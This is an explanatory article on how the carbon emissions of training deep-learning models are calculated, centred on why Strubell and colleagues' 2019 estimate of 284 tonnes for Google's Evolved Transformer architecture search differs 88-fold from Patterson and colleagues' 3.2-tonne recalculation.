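# Estimates of the carbon emissions of training deep-learning models, and why they differ by orders of magnitude

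## How the carbon footprint of a training run is calculated

The carbon footprint of training a neural network is the greenhouse gas emitted because of the training, mostly by the power stations that supply the computers. Estimates can differ widely even for the same piece of work. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) put one automated search for a better translation network at 284 tonnes, while *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the same search at 3.2 tonnes. Across different models, published figures span a factor of about 60 million. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports less than 2.4 kilograms for a small translation model, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates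 150,000 tonnes for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

All these figures are in CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, which expresses every greenhouse gas as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. A gram of methane, for instance, causes about 28 times as much warming over a century as a gram of CO2, so it counts as about 28 grams of CO2e.

### Training, development and search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To set them, a training program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Using the trained model to compute an output for a new input is called inference, and a figure for training excludes it. Each query uses little electricity, but the queries continue for as long as the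 model is in service. Patterson and colleagues found that inference accounted for about three-fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning, and training for two-fifths.

"Training" can mean only the final run, which produces the released model, or it can also include development runs, which are the experiments, tuning and failed runs that precede or accompany it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) includes among development runs searches for good settings, trials of different data mixtures, and ablations, in which researchers remove one ingredient to see what it contributed. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final runs. A correct figure for a final run may therefore cover only a small part of the emissions from making the model.

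Neural architecture search (NAS) is a separate job from training a model. A search program automatically trains many candidate networks to find a better architecture, which is the arrangement of a network's layers and connections. To save computation, it often compares the candidates on a proxy task, a smaller version of the real training job. In an analogy from Patterson and colleagues, the search is like optimising the design of an LED light bulb on a supercomputer, training is like manufacturing a bulb, and inference is like customers lighting their homes. Many later models can reuse one design, so adding the search's full emissions to each model's total counts the same emissions repeatedly.

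### From chips and hours to tonnes

Whatever the job, the basic calculation has two steps:

energy = number of chips × hours × average power per chip × PUE

CO2e = energy × carbon intensity

The number of chips and the hours they run affect the estimate only through their product, which is measured in chip-hours. Sixteen chips running for 24 hours use 384 chip-hours, as do eight chips running for 48 hours. Most developers train on GPUs (graphics processing units), which are general-purpose parallel chips. Google also has its own TPUs (tensor processing units), which it designed for neural networks.

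Power is harder to determine. Chip makers publish a rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), which is the design limit under full load. Researchers without a measurement often use this figure instead, as Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) did in *Counting Carbon*, a survey of 95 models. Actual power use can be higher or lower. Patterson and colleagues report that Google's TPU v3 chips, rated at 450 watts, averaged 283 watts in training, even with each chip's share of the memory, fans, networking and host processor included. Nvidia's V100 GPUs, rated at 300 watts, averaged 325 watts on the same basis.

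Morrison and colleagues sampled the power of the GPUs alone and multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server. If that factor is right, counting only the GPUs leaves out about two-fifths of the server's energy use.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.1, every kilowatt-hour the computers use requires another 0.1 kilowatt-hours for cooling and power conversion. The industry average in 2020 was 1.58, while the large cloud companies were at about 1.1.

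Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per unit of electricity, in kilograms per kilowatt-hour (equivalently, tonnes per megawatt-hour). It varies far more than PUE does. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste et al., 2019) gives a range from 0.02 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in Quebec to 0.82 where the electricity comes entirely from fossil fuels. The location of a training run can therefore change its calculated footprint by a factor of about 40.

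Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips for 500 hours, or 500,000 chip-hours, and each chip with its share of the server draws 0.7 kilowatts. The computers use 350 megawatt-hours, and multiplying by a PUE of 1.1 gives a total of 385 megawatt-hours. If the grid emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2e per megawatt-hour, the run causes 154 tonnes of emissions, compared with about 19 tonnes if the grid emits 0.05.

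### When the hours are unknown

Many developers never publish how long they trained or on how many chips. An estimator can then start from the amount of computation, counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. For a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

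Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explain the 6. Passing an example forward through the network takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or four per connection, which brings the total to about six.

The rule omits attention, the step in which the network relates each token to the others in the same text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* estimates that attention becomes the larger part of the computation at about 64,000 tokens of text for a model with an internal width of about 8,000, so the omission is minor for shorter texts. Sparse models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the rule needs their number of active parameters, but developers often advertise the total.

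The next step turns operations into time:

chip-hours = training FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the most operations per second the chip can theoretically perform. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models.

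Suppose the invented company had disclosed only that its model has 20 billion parameters and was trained on 6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. If the chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second and run at 40% utilisation, the job takes 500,000 chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. But an outsider has to guess the utilisation. A guess of 30% gives 667,000 chip-hours and 513 megawatt-hours, and a guess of 50% gives 400,000 chip-hours and 308 megawatt-hours.

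*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to thousands of open models and adds an allowance for restarts, debugging and warm-up. Its general formula also multiplies the chip's power by its utilisation. The calculation of the hours already divides by utilisation, so the two cancel, and an inefficient run comes out with the same emissions as an efficient one. This would be right only if power fell in proportion to utilisation, and OpenAI's measurements for GPT-3, which Patterson and colleagues report, suggest that it does not. The V100 chips ran at 24.6 trillion FLOPs per second, a fifth of their peak of 125 trillion, but each still drew 330 watts, including its share of the server's power.

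Energy use can't be reliably estimated from a FLOP count alone. Fetching a number from main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as one 16-bit operation, according to Patterson and colleagues, so two programs with equal FLOPs can use very different amounts of electricity. They cite an automated search that found models that ran faster despite performing 2.4 times as many operations.

### How errors multiply

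Because the formula is a chain of multiplications, an error in any input changes the result in the same proportion, and errors in the same direction compound. Suppose an outsider gets all four inputs of the invented run somewhat too high:

| Input | True value | Outsider's guess | Guess ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 500,000 | 667,000 | 1.33 |
| Power per chip (kW) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.29 |
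| PUE | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| Carbon intensity (t/MWh) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| **CO2e (t)** | **154** | **450** | **2.9** |

Each guess is off by no more than about 36% and would look reasonable, but the total is nearly three times too high. If the company had trained on the clean grid, where the true figure is 19 tonnes, the estimate of 450 tonnes would be 23 times too high.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a plausible total is poor evidence that the inputs are correct. Patterson and colleagues compared two online calculators with their own results for the same models. One calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times their figures, and the other's were 0.91 to 2.42 times. Ordinary mistakes about power, PUE and location tend to produce gaps of that size. An 88-fold gap must have some further cause, such as a mistake about what the computers were doing.

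### Manufacturing and clean-energy contracts

Two people can agree on every input above and still report different totals because they set different boundaries on what to count or credit clean electricity differently.

Operational emissions come from the electricity that runs the computers and their data centre, and the formula above covers only these. Embodied emissions come from making the chips, servers and buildings. An estimator spreads them over the equipment's working life and assigns each run a share. Morrison and colleagues assume that a GPU lasts four years and estimate 0.013 kilograms per GPU-hour, which they call a rough approximation because manufacturers do not disclose the data. At that rate, the invented run's embodied emissions would be 6.5 tonnes, adding 4% to the 154 tonnes from the dirtier grid or about a third to the 19 tonnes from the cleaner one.

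*The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) cites figures for Google's TPUs of 38 to 114 grams of embodied emissions and 316 to 929 grams of operational emissions per 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which makes the embodied part about a tenth of the total. Because this share depends so much on the grid and on guesses about manufacturing, it makes sense to report the two parts separately, as *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) advises.

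Crediting clean electricity can change the total much more. The GHG Protocol, which publishes widely used rules for corporate emissions accounting, requires companies to report the emissions from their electricity in two ways, both defined in its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based accounting is based on the company's own electricity purchases, so it credits clean electricity that the company has contracted for or bought certificates for.

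Current rules let a company match its electricity use with certificates over a whole year and a wide area. For example, GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* describes a building in California that can cover its use at night with certificates for power generated in Texas during the day. Hourly matching is stricter because it credits clean electricity only if it was generated in the same hour and on the same grid as the consumption. The GHG Protocol has proposed requiring hourly matching for large organisations, but the proposal received little support in a consultation that ended in January 2026. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several approaches, so annual matching is still allowed.

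The choice of accounting method can change the total more than any input to the formula. If the hypothetical company bought certificates for all 385 megawatt-hours, its market-based total would be zero, but its location-based total on the dirtier grid would still be 154 tonnes. If hourly matching covered only 60% of the consumption and the rest counted at the grid average, the total would be 62 tonnes.

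### Three kinds of evidence

The inputs to all these calculations come from three kinds of evidence.

Metered energy comes from instruments or software that record the computers' power draw as they run. Morrison and colleagues, for example, sampled the power draw of each GPU more than once a second.

Researchers can calculate a training run's emissions from the hardware, training time and location that the developer has disclosed, using standard values for the rest of the formula. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia asked the first authors of 500 papers for missing details and obtained enough information for 95 models. The online calculator that Lacoste and colleagues built applies the same method to the chip type, training hours and region that a user enters.

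Outsiders can estimate the main inputs from public information. For Grok 4, Epoch AI started with known details about the training of its predecessor, Grok 3, and made an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training.

Many estimates combine the three. Wang and colleagues sorted 5,227 popular open models into three tiers by how much their developers had disclosed, used patterns from the best-documented tier to fill gaps in the next, and relied on rough assumptions for the last. They estimated total emissions of 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000.

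## The 2019 estimate of 284 tonnes

The 284-tonne figure comes from a six-page paper by Strubell and colleagues, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The paper is as much about money as carbon. They wanted researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which builds software to handle human language, to see the money spent and carbon emitted in training and developing their models. They measured the power draw of well-known models, combined it with training times published by others, and added a full account of one of their own projects. The architecture search takes up two of the eight rows in their table.

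### From a day of measurements to a full training run

The models were the Transformer, a translation network from 2017; ELMo and BERT, which convert text into a numerical form that other programs can use; and GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. Strubell and colleagues trained each model with its default settings for up to a day, on a single Nvidia Titan X GPU or, for ELMo, on three GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. Software repeatedly measured the power draw of the GPUs and of the CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, and the researchers averaged the readings. A day was too short to finish training, but they needed only the average power from these runs. They took most of the full training times from the original papers, BERT's from a figure Nvidia had published for its GPUs, and GPT-2's from what its developers had said on Reddit.

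They then used the standard calculation, adding the power of the CPU and memory to that of the GPUs. They used a PUE of 1.58, from a 2018 survey of data centres around the world, and a carbon intensity of 0.954 pounds (0.433 kilograms) per kilowatt-hour, the US Environmental Protection Agency's average for American electricity.

Transformer (Big), the larger version of the translation network, has 213 million parameters. Its developers trained it on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs for 84 hours, and the 2019 paper gives the power as 1,515 watts for the eight GPUs with their CPU and memory. The calculation is short:

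1,515 W × 84 h = 127 kWh

127 kWh × 1.58 = 201 kWh

201 kWh × 0.954 = 192 lb, or 87 kg

The power figure is the least reliable of these inputs. It works out at 189 watts per GPU, and the paper describes no measurements on P100s, so the reading presumably came from the Titan X. Patterson and colleagues later measured 296 watts per P100 for the same model, counting everything in the rack, including fans, power supplies and network equipment. They also suspected that Nvidia's measuring tool, which sampled once a minute, had introduced errors. At 296 watts, the run's emissions would be about 136 kilograms, so the 2019 method probably underestimated the emissions of an ordinary training run.

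The PUE of 1.58, by contrast, biases the estimate upward. Many cloud companies reported averages below 1.2 at the time, as the same three researchers acknowledged a year later. They kept 1.58 because GPUs give off up to 66% more heat than the equipment in a standard data centre, and they "split the difference". This argument is weak because a chip turns the electricity it draws into heat. A hotter chip therefore raises the computers' energy use as well as the cooling load, and the ratio between them need not change much.

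They had a better reason for using the US average carbon intensity. Amazon Web Services was the largest cloud provider, and according to a Greenpeace report it got 17% of its energy from renewable sources, the same share as the United States as a whole. Its shares of coal and gas were also fairly close to the national ones. Google got 56% of its energy from renewable sources, according to the same report. The estimates therefore describe an average American data centre, or roughly an Amazon one, rather than one of Google's. Patterson and colleagues also read the search estimate as a hypothetical run on P100s in an average US data centre.

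### Results from 12 kilograms to 284 tonnes

The paper gives emissions in pounds. In metric units, the results are:

| Job | CO2e (lb) | CO2e (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Base), one run | 26 | 12 |
| The researchers' own language pipeline, one run | 39 | 18 |
| Transformer (Big), one run | 192 | 87 |
| ELMo, one run | 262 | 119 |
| BERT (Base), one run on 64 GPUs | 1,438 | 652 |
| The language pipeline, all development | 78,468 | 35,600 |
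| Architecture search | 626,155 | 284,000 |

For comparison, Strubell and colleagues listed emissions of 1,984 pounds (900 kilograms) for one passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco, 36,156 pounds (16 tonnes) for an average American over a year, and 126,000 pounds (57 tonnes) for an average car over its lifetime, including fuel.

Each individual training run in the table emits less than a tonne. The largest, for BERT, emits about three-quarters as much as the flight. The two totals above a tonne each cover thousands of runs, and they are based on very different evidence.

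### Developing a language pipeline

The 35.6-tonne estimate is for Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention, a model that Strubell and others had published in 2018. It analyses sentences by labelling parts of speech and identifying which words depend on which and who did what to whom. The paper won an award at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. Strubell and colleagues chose the model as a typical project that they could document completely.

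A single run took 120 GPU-hours, but the logs of the whole project cover 4,789 jobs over 172 days. The shortest job lasted three minutes, which suggests that it crashed, and the longest lasted nine days. Many of the jobs belonged to the project's 123 grid searches, in which researchers train a model repeatedly with different combinations of settings. Together the jobs used 9,998 GPU-days, or 27 years on one GPU. This is an average of 58 GPUs running continuously throughout the project.

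That is about 2,000 times the computation of one run, and the emissions rise in proportion, from 39 pounds to 78,468. At 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour, the larger figure corresponds to 82 megawatt-hours, which matches the paper's electricity cost of $9,870 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the same GPU time from a cloud company would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. Electricity is a small part of that bill, so a researcher who pays for the computing has little financial reason to consider energy use.

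They also estimated the emissions from a smaller job, adapting the finished model to a new dataset. They assumed 24 runs at 39 pounds each, or about 425 kilograms in total.

The development total is better supported than the search figure, because the hours come from the project's own logs. But it covers only one project, and the factor of 2,000 can't be applied to other models. One run of this model needed five days on one GPU, so repeating it took little computation. Patterson and colleagues point out that developers can't do many full runs of a model that takes a month to train. They mention an automated search whose exploration used about as much computation as the final training.

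### Extrapolating the architecture search

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes an evolutionary search at Google for a better translation network. The program started with a population of designs seeded with the original Transformer, then trained and scored each one. It repeatedly copied high-scoring designs with small random changes and discarded low-scoring ones, until it had tried about 15,000 designs.

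Training every candidate at length would have taken a great deal of computation, so the researchers set hurdles based on the candidates' scores. Each new candidate first trained for 60,000 steps. In each step, a network processes a batch of examples and adjusts its parameters once. Once the program had enough scores to set a hurdle, only candidates that beat it trained for another 60,000 steps, and those that also beat a second hurdle trained for 120,000 more. More than 13,000 candidates never passed the first hurdle. The search took 979 million steps, instead of the 3.6 billion needed to train every candidate for the full 240,000.

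So and colleagues published no energy figure, but they did publish the number of steps. Strubell and colleagues needed a time per step, and they took it from Transformer (Big), which had trained for 300,000 steps in 84 hours on eight P100s. The rest is multiplication:

84 h ÷ 300,000 steps = 0.00028 h per step, or about one second

979,000,000 steps × 0.00028 h = 274,120 h on eight GPUs

274,120 h × 1,515 W × 1.58 = 656,347 kWh

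656,347 kWh × 0.954 = 626,155 lb, or 284 t

The hours amount to 31 years on one eight-GPU machine, or 2.2 million GPU-hours. Nobody had measured any part of the search, so the six digits in 626,155 reflect only the arithmetic. The whole figure depends on the assumption that an average step of the search took as long, on the same eight GPUs, as a training step of Transformer (Big). If the average step had taken a tenth as long, the total would be 28 tonnes.

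The same table has a second row for the search, which Google had run on its own TPU v2 chips. So and colleagues reported that 300,000 steps took about 10 hours on one of these chips. At that speed, 979 million steps take 32,633 hours, but the table gives 32,623, apparently by mistake. Strubell and colleagues left the power and emissions blank in this row because there was too little public information about how much power TPUs drew. The table therefore estimates emissions only for running the search on GPUs.

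The two rows imply, implausibly, that a TPU is 67 times as fast as a P100. Patterson and colleagues later found the TPU v2 only 4.3 times as fast on Transformer (Big). Most of the difference arises because the rows describe different jobs. The 10 hours were for a network of the smaller base size, while the GPU row uses the speed of the big one. Patterson and colleagues give the TPU v2's rated power as 280 watts. With that figure and the 2019 paper's PUE and carbon intensity, the blank cell would have been about 6 tonnes. Google's own recalculation gave 3.2 tonnes.

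The two rows also give very different costs for renting the computing: $44,000 to $147,000 on TPUs and $943,000 to $3.2 million on GPUs. In the text of the paper, Strubell and colleagues used the TPU price. They wrote that the search had improved the best score for English-to-German translation by just 0.1 on the BLEU scale, which measures how closely a machine's translations match human ones, at a cost of at least $150,000 and "non-trivial carbon emissions". The search also produced a more efficient design, which the 0.1 gain does not reflect. One version outscored Transformer (Big) with 44.8% fewer operations, according to So and colleagues.

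Strubell later defended the estimates in a Twitter thread as "completely reasonable" given what the researchers knew in 2019. She accepted that Google's figures were technically more correct, but said this was mainly because Google could use proprietary information such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. Patterson and colleagues likewise call the errors understandable for people without access to internal data. That is a good defence of the assumptions about power and the data centre, but a weaker one for the time per step, since the 10-hour figure was public and the 2019 paper used it in the TPU row.

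### Five car lifetimes

The comparison with cars comes from a table on the first page of the paper. It lists emissions from a flight, an average person's year and a car's lifetime, followed by four estimates for NLP models. The 284-tonne estimate, given as 626,155 pounds, is 4.97 times the car's 126,000 pounds. Strubell and colleagues never wrote "five cars", and their text outside the table does not mention cars.

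The table's layout made the number easy to misread. The four NLP estimates are headed "Training one model (GPU)", although two of them cover thousands of runs. The figure for Transformer (Big) is 192 pounds, and the figure on the line below, "w/ neural architecture search", is 626,155. A reader unfamiliar with architecture search could take the second figure for the emissions from training one model by a more elaborate method. The headline of Karen Hao's article in MIT Technology Review, which Boing Boing (2019) linked to that June, attributed the lifetime emissions of five cars to "a single AI model".

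### The authors' revision in 2020

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum halved their estimate in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (2020). They kept the measurements, the hours and the PUE but cut the carbon intensity from 0.954 to 0.477 pounds per kilowatt-hour. Their 2019 figure for Amazon relied on a 2016 source, and according to newer reports, half of Amazon's energy was renewable. The estimate for the search fell to 313,078 pounds (142 tonnes), or about two and a half car lifetimes. The estimate for BERT fell to 719 pounds and the one for Transformer (Big) to 96.

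By their own reasoning, they should have cut the figure by slightly less than half. They assumed that the non-renewable half of Amazon's energy came from gas, coal and nuclear power in the same proportions as in the United States overall. But the US average of 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour already included 17% renewable energy. If renewables emit nothing, the other 83% must average 1.15 pounds, and half of that is 0.57. The search's emissions would then be about 171 tonnes.

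The revision did not change the time per step, which contained the larger error, and the figures still did not describe Google's data centres. Strubell and colleagues noted that Google bought enough renewable energy to match its annual consumption but still relied on other sources at some times and places. They wrote that Google therefore had a real carbon footprint, but that the figure was not public.

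### Recommendations

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues asked other researchers to report training time, the computing resources required, and how sensitive a model is to its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training starts. They did not ask for energy use or carbon emissions. A sensitive model needs many trial runs whenever someone applies it to new data, so reporting sensitivity would help later users estimate how much computing they will need. To compare models fairly, researchers would also need a measure of training time that does not depend on the hardware, and Strubell and colleagues suggested counting the operations needed until a model stops improving.

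They also recommended that governments fund a shared computing centre for universities. Most of the models they studied came from outside universities, and they argued that the cost of computing shut out academics with good ideas and favoured groups that already had money. They estimated that enough servers for the language pipeline project would cost $145,000 plus electricity, about half the price of renting cloud GPUs on demand, and other projects could use the machines afterwards.

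They also called for more efficient hardware and algorithms. They pointed out that developers could tune a model with fewer runs by trying settings at random, or by using a statistical model to choose the next ones, instead of trying every combination in a grid. They complained that NLP researchers rarely used the existing software for this, probably because it did not work easily with the most popular tools for building neural networks.

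The 2020 paper adds a fourth recommendation, that researchers pay attention to the energy sources behind their computing. This time, Strubell and colleagues asked researchers to report their carbon footprint and pointed them to the online calculator that Lacoste and colleagues had just built.

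## Google's recalculation of the same search at 3.2 tonnes

In 2021 Patterson and colleagues, a group from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, recalculated the emissions of the search that Strubell and colleagues had put at 284 tonnes. They arrived at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The group included David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le, who had designed and run the search. Most of the difference comes from the size of the computing job, and much less from the type of chip and the data centre.

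### How the search worked

To let a program alter a network's design, So and colleagues wrote each design as a list of 156 choices. These include the kind of layer at each position, the width of its output and the earlier outputs it receives. The list allows about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ designs, including the original Transformer.

The program kept a population of 100 designs. In each cycle, it drew 30 designs at random and copied the best one, giving each of the 156 choices in the design a 2.5% chance of changing, so a typical copy differed from its parent in about four places. It trained the new design to translate English into German and scored it on sentences not used in training. Then it drew another 30 designs, deleted the worst and added the new one to the population.

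The score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a network is about each next word. The program added its first hurdle after 5,000 candidates and its second after another 5,000, and set both from the average scores of designs in the population. Every candidate trained for at least 60,000 steps, and those first 60,000 steps per candidate made up about 900 million of the search's 979 million. So and colleagues then trained the 20 best designs for 300,000 steps each and named the winner the Evolved Transformer.

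Strubell and colleagues used the figure of 979 million steps, so their estimate already allowed for the early elimination of weak candidates. They miscalculated the emissions from each step.

### A smaller network and a smaller batch

The candidates were about the size of Transformer (Base), which has about 64 million parameters, but the 2019 estimate assumed that each was the size of Transformer (Big), which has 213 million. On eight P100 GPUs, Transformer (Base) had trained for 100,000 steps in 12 hours, or 0.43 seconds per step. Transformer (Big) had taken about one second per step, 2.3 times as long.

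The search also used smaller batches. The original Transformer trained on about 32,768 tokens per step, with 4,096 on each of eight GPUs, while each candidate in the search trained on 4,096 tokens per step on a single chip. Eight GPUs running in parallel process the full batch in about the time one GPU takes to process an eighth of it, so the search needed one chip for each step where the 2019 estimate had assumed eight.

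Patterson and colleagues first corrected only these two assumptions, and kept the P100s and the average American data centre:

2019 estimate: 8 GPUs × 979,000,000 steps × 0.00028 h = 2,192,960 GPU-hours

Corrected: 1 GPU × 979,000,000 steps × 0.00012 h = 117,480 GPU-hours

The 2019 figures for power, PUE and carbon intensity give 0.2855 pounds of CO2e per GPU-hour. At that rate, the total falls from 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) to 33,544 pounds (15.2 tonnes), a reduction by a factor of 18.7 (8 × 2.33).

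Patterson and colleagues call the smaller job a proxy task and blame the error on a misunderstanding about it. But So and colleagues wrote in the original paper that they "could not find a proxy task that gave adequate signal". They had tried using only a fraction of the training text and stopping the training very early, but neither predicted well how good a design would be. They therefore searched on the full set of translations, with a small network and a small batch, and enlarged the winning design afterwards. This was a proxy task by Patterson and colleagues' definition, but someone reading the original paper in 2019 could easily have concluded that the search had used the full-size job.

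### The chip, the data centre and the grid

The remaining corrections replace the average American data centre with the one in Georgia where Google ran the search in December 2018.

Google used TPU v2 chips, which needed 32,633 chip-hours for the search instead of 117,480. Each drew 208 watts, including its share of the server, compared with the 2019 estimate of 189 watts for a P100. The TPU was therefore 3.6 times as fast for slightly more power, and used 3.3 times less energy for the same work, largely because Google had designed it for neural networks. The data centre's PUE was 1.10 instead of 1.58, which reduces the total by another factor of 1.4. The local grid emitted 0.431 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly the US average that Strubell and colleagues had used. The full calculation for the actual search is:

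32,633 h × 208 W × 1.10 = 7,466 kWh

7,466 kWh × 0.431 kg/kWh = 3,218 kg, or 3.2 t

The corrections combine as follows, with the last column giving the estimate after each one:

| Correction | 2019 assumption | Google's search | Reduction | CO2e (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer (Big) | Transformer (Base) | 2.3 | 122 |
| Batch | 32,768 tokens on 8 chips | 4,096 tokens on 1 chip | 8 | 15.2 |
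| Chip | P100 | TPU v2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | 0.433 | 0.431 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The difference between GPUs and TPUs explains a factor of only 3.3 out of the 88. Even with full knowledge of Google's chips, Strubell and colleagues would still have estimated about 87 tonnes because they misread the workload. Reading it correctly would have lowered their estimate to 15.2 tonnes, even with no knowledge of the chips.

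Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, splits the factor of 88 into a factor of 18.7 for the workload and a factor of 5 for Google's hardware and data centre. These multiply to about 93 because the 5 is rounded up from 4.7. The 2021 paper slightly misstates two figures, giving the carbon intensity used in 2019 as 0.423 instead of 0.433 and the P100 hours as 117,780 instead of 117,480. Neither error changes the result noticeably.

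The 3.2 tonnes do not depend on any credit for clean-energy contracts, because Patterson and colleagues list the same carbon intensity for the Georgia data centre before and after matching its electricity use with clean energy hour by hour. They add that repeating the search in Iowa would emit 0.6 tonnes, 476 times less than the 2019 estimate, but that figure depends on crediting Google's wind power hourly, which gives a carbon intensity of 0.080 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The Iowa grid itself emitted 0.478 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so with location-based accounting the move would raise the search's emissions to 3.6 tonnes.

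### The blank row in the 2019 table

Google's measurement of 208 watts makes it possible to fill in the 2019 paper's blank TPU row more accurately than the chip's rated power does. The following check is new arithmetic that appears in neither paper. It uses the 2019 paper's own hours, PUE and carbon intensity:

32,623 h × 208 W × 1.58 = 10,721 kWh

10,721 kWh × 0.954 lb/kWh = 10,228 lb, or 4.6 t

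This is 1.4 times Google's result, and nearly all of the remaining difference comes from the PUE. Strubell and colleagues lacked one wattage figure, so they left blank a row that would have been nearly correct. That left the 284 tonnes in the row above as the paper's only emissions estimate for the search.

The two rows imply a 67-fold difference in speed. By Google's figures, the workload accounts for a factor of 18.7 and the chips for a factor of 3.6.

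### How far to trust the correction

Patterson and colleagues accept part of the blame for the error, agreeing that the information needed for an accurate estimate was "scattered in several subsections" of the original paper. The network's size and training speed appear where the paper explains the hurdles, the batch size where it describes the datasets, the use of a single chip per candidate among the search settings, and the number of steps in the results.

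An earlier version of the paper, from February 2019, was even more confusing. In it, So and colleagues gave the batch size as about 870,000 tokens, more than 200 times the 4,096 per chip in the version they published that June. Its readers had reason to think that each step was larger than usual.

Patterson and colleagues thank Strubell, whose estimate they corrected, for several suggestions, including the idea of adding data on five large models. They also thank Strubell's co-authors, Ganesh and McCallum, for help and feedback. They used the episode to argue that researchers should publish their own energy use and emissions, since even a careful outsider can make mistakes when estimating them later.

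The people correcting the estimate had an interest in the result, since most of them worked for Google and they included all three creators of the search. Outsiders can't check the 208 watts, which Google measured on its own machines, or the carbon intensity for that month.

Plausible errors in these inputs would explain little of the gap between the two estimates. The hours follow from the 979 million steps, at 10 hours per 300,000, that So and colleagues reported in 2019. The PUE is public, and the carbon intensity is close to the national average. If the actual power had been twice what Google reported, the search would have emitted 6.4 tonnes, and the 2019 estimate would still have been 44 times too high.

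The chip-hours are a little less certain. Patterson and colleagues list 200 chips running for 6.8 days, but So and colleagues wrote that the main search had used 270. This discrepancy does not affect the emissions, which depend only on the product of chips and days. But that product exactly matches the published training speed, which suggests that Patterson and colleagues calculated it from that speed rather than from the search's logs. If so, it leaves out any time the chips spent scoring candidates, waiting for work or repeating failed jobs. Including that time could plausibly raise the total by some tens of percent, but not by a factor of 10.

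Strubell and colleagues used average values for the data centre and the grid, so their 2019 estimate is for a search on P100s in a typical data centre, not in one of Google's. Only the misread workload is an error in an estimate of that kind. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge this distinction when they write that the estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for one like Google, although their introduction mentions only the factor of 88.

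The estimate of 15.2 tonnes for a typical data centre may be too low, because it uses the 2019 power estimate of 189 watts per P100. Google measured an average of 271 watts per P100 over three jobs, including this search. At that power, the search would emit about 22 tonnes in a typical data centre, and the 2019 emissions estimate would be 13 times too high.

### What the 3.2 tonnes leave out

Both estimates cover only the main search. To test their method, So and colleagues also ran smaller searches with six versions of it, three times each. The version they chose took an average of 422 million steps per search, and they allowed 446 million per search for the four versions without hurdles. They did not publish the number for the sixth version, which started from random designs instead of the Transformer. If it was similar to the others, the 18 test searches took about 7.9 billion steps,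 eight times as many as the main search.

At the same emissions per step, the tests would add about 26 tonnes, for a total of about 29. The tests were useful in showing, for instance, that starting from random designs produced networks worse than the original Transformer. But they were development runs, like the thousands of jobs behind Strubell and colleagues' language pipeline, and a full account of the project would include them. The final training of the 20 best designs adds almost nothing, because it took only 6 million steps.

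The omission does not affect the factor of 88, since both estimates left out the tests. It does matter for the claim that the search has saved at least as much carbon as it emitted.

### Whether reuse repays the search

Patterson and colleagues argue that judging a search by its emissions alone is misleading, because developers search only once for each kind of problem and set of possible designs. For example, So and colleagues found the Evolved Transformer by training on translation, and Google later used it without a new search for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters.

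Training Meena emitted 96.4 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimate that an ordinary Transformer would have emitted 48.5 tonnes more, a saving 15 times the emissions of the search. A design that lowers the energy of every later run can offset large initial emissions, but the size of this saving is much less certain.

The saving of 48.5 tonnes implies that an ordinary Transformer would have needed 1.5 times as much energy as Meena's Evolved Transformer. Patterson and colleagues did not measure the saving by training a second Meena with the ordinary design. In their measurements of translation models on TPU v2 chips, Transformer (Big) used 40 kilowatt-hours and an Evolved Transformer of equal quality used 30, a ratio of 1.33. For Meena, that ratio would give a saving of 32 tonnes. But Google trained Meena on the newer TPU v3, for which the paper's figures imply a ratio of only about 1.2 and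 a saving of about 20 tonnes.

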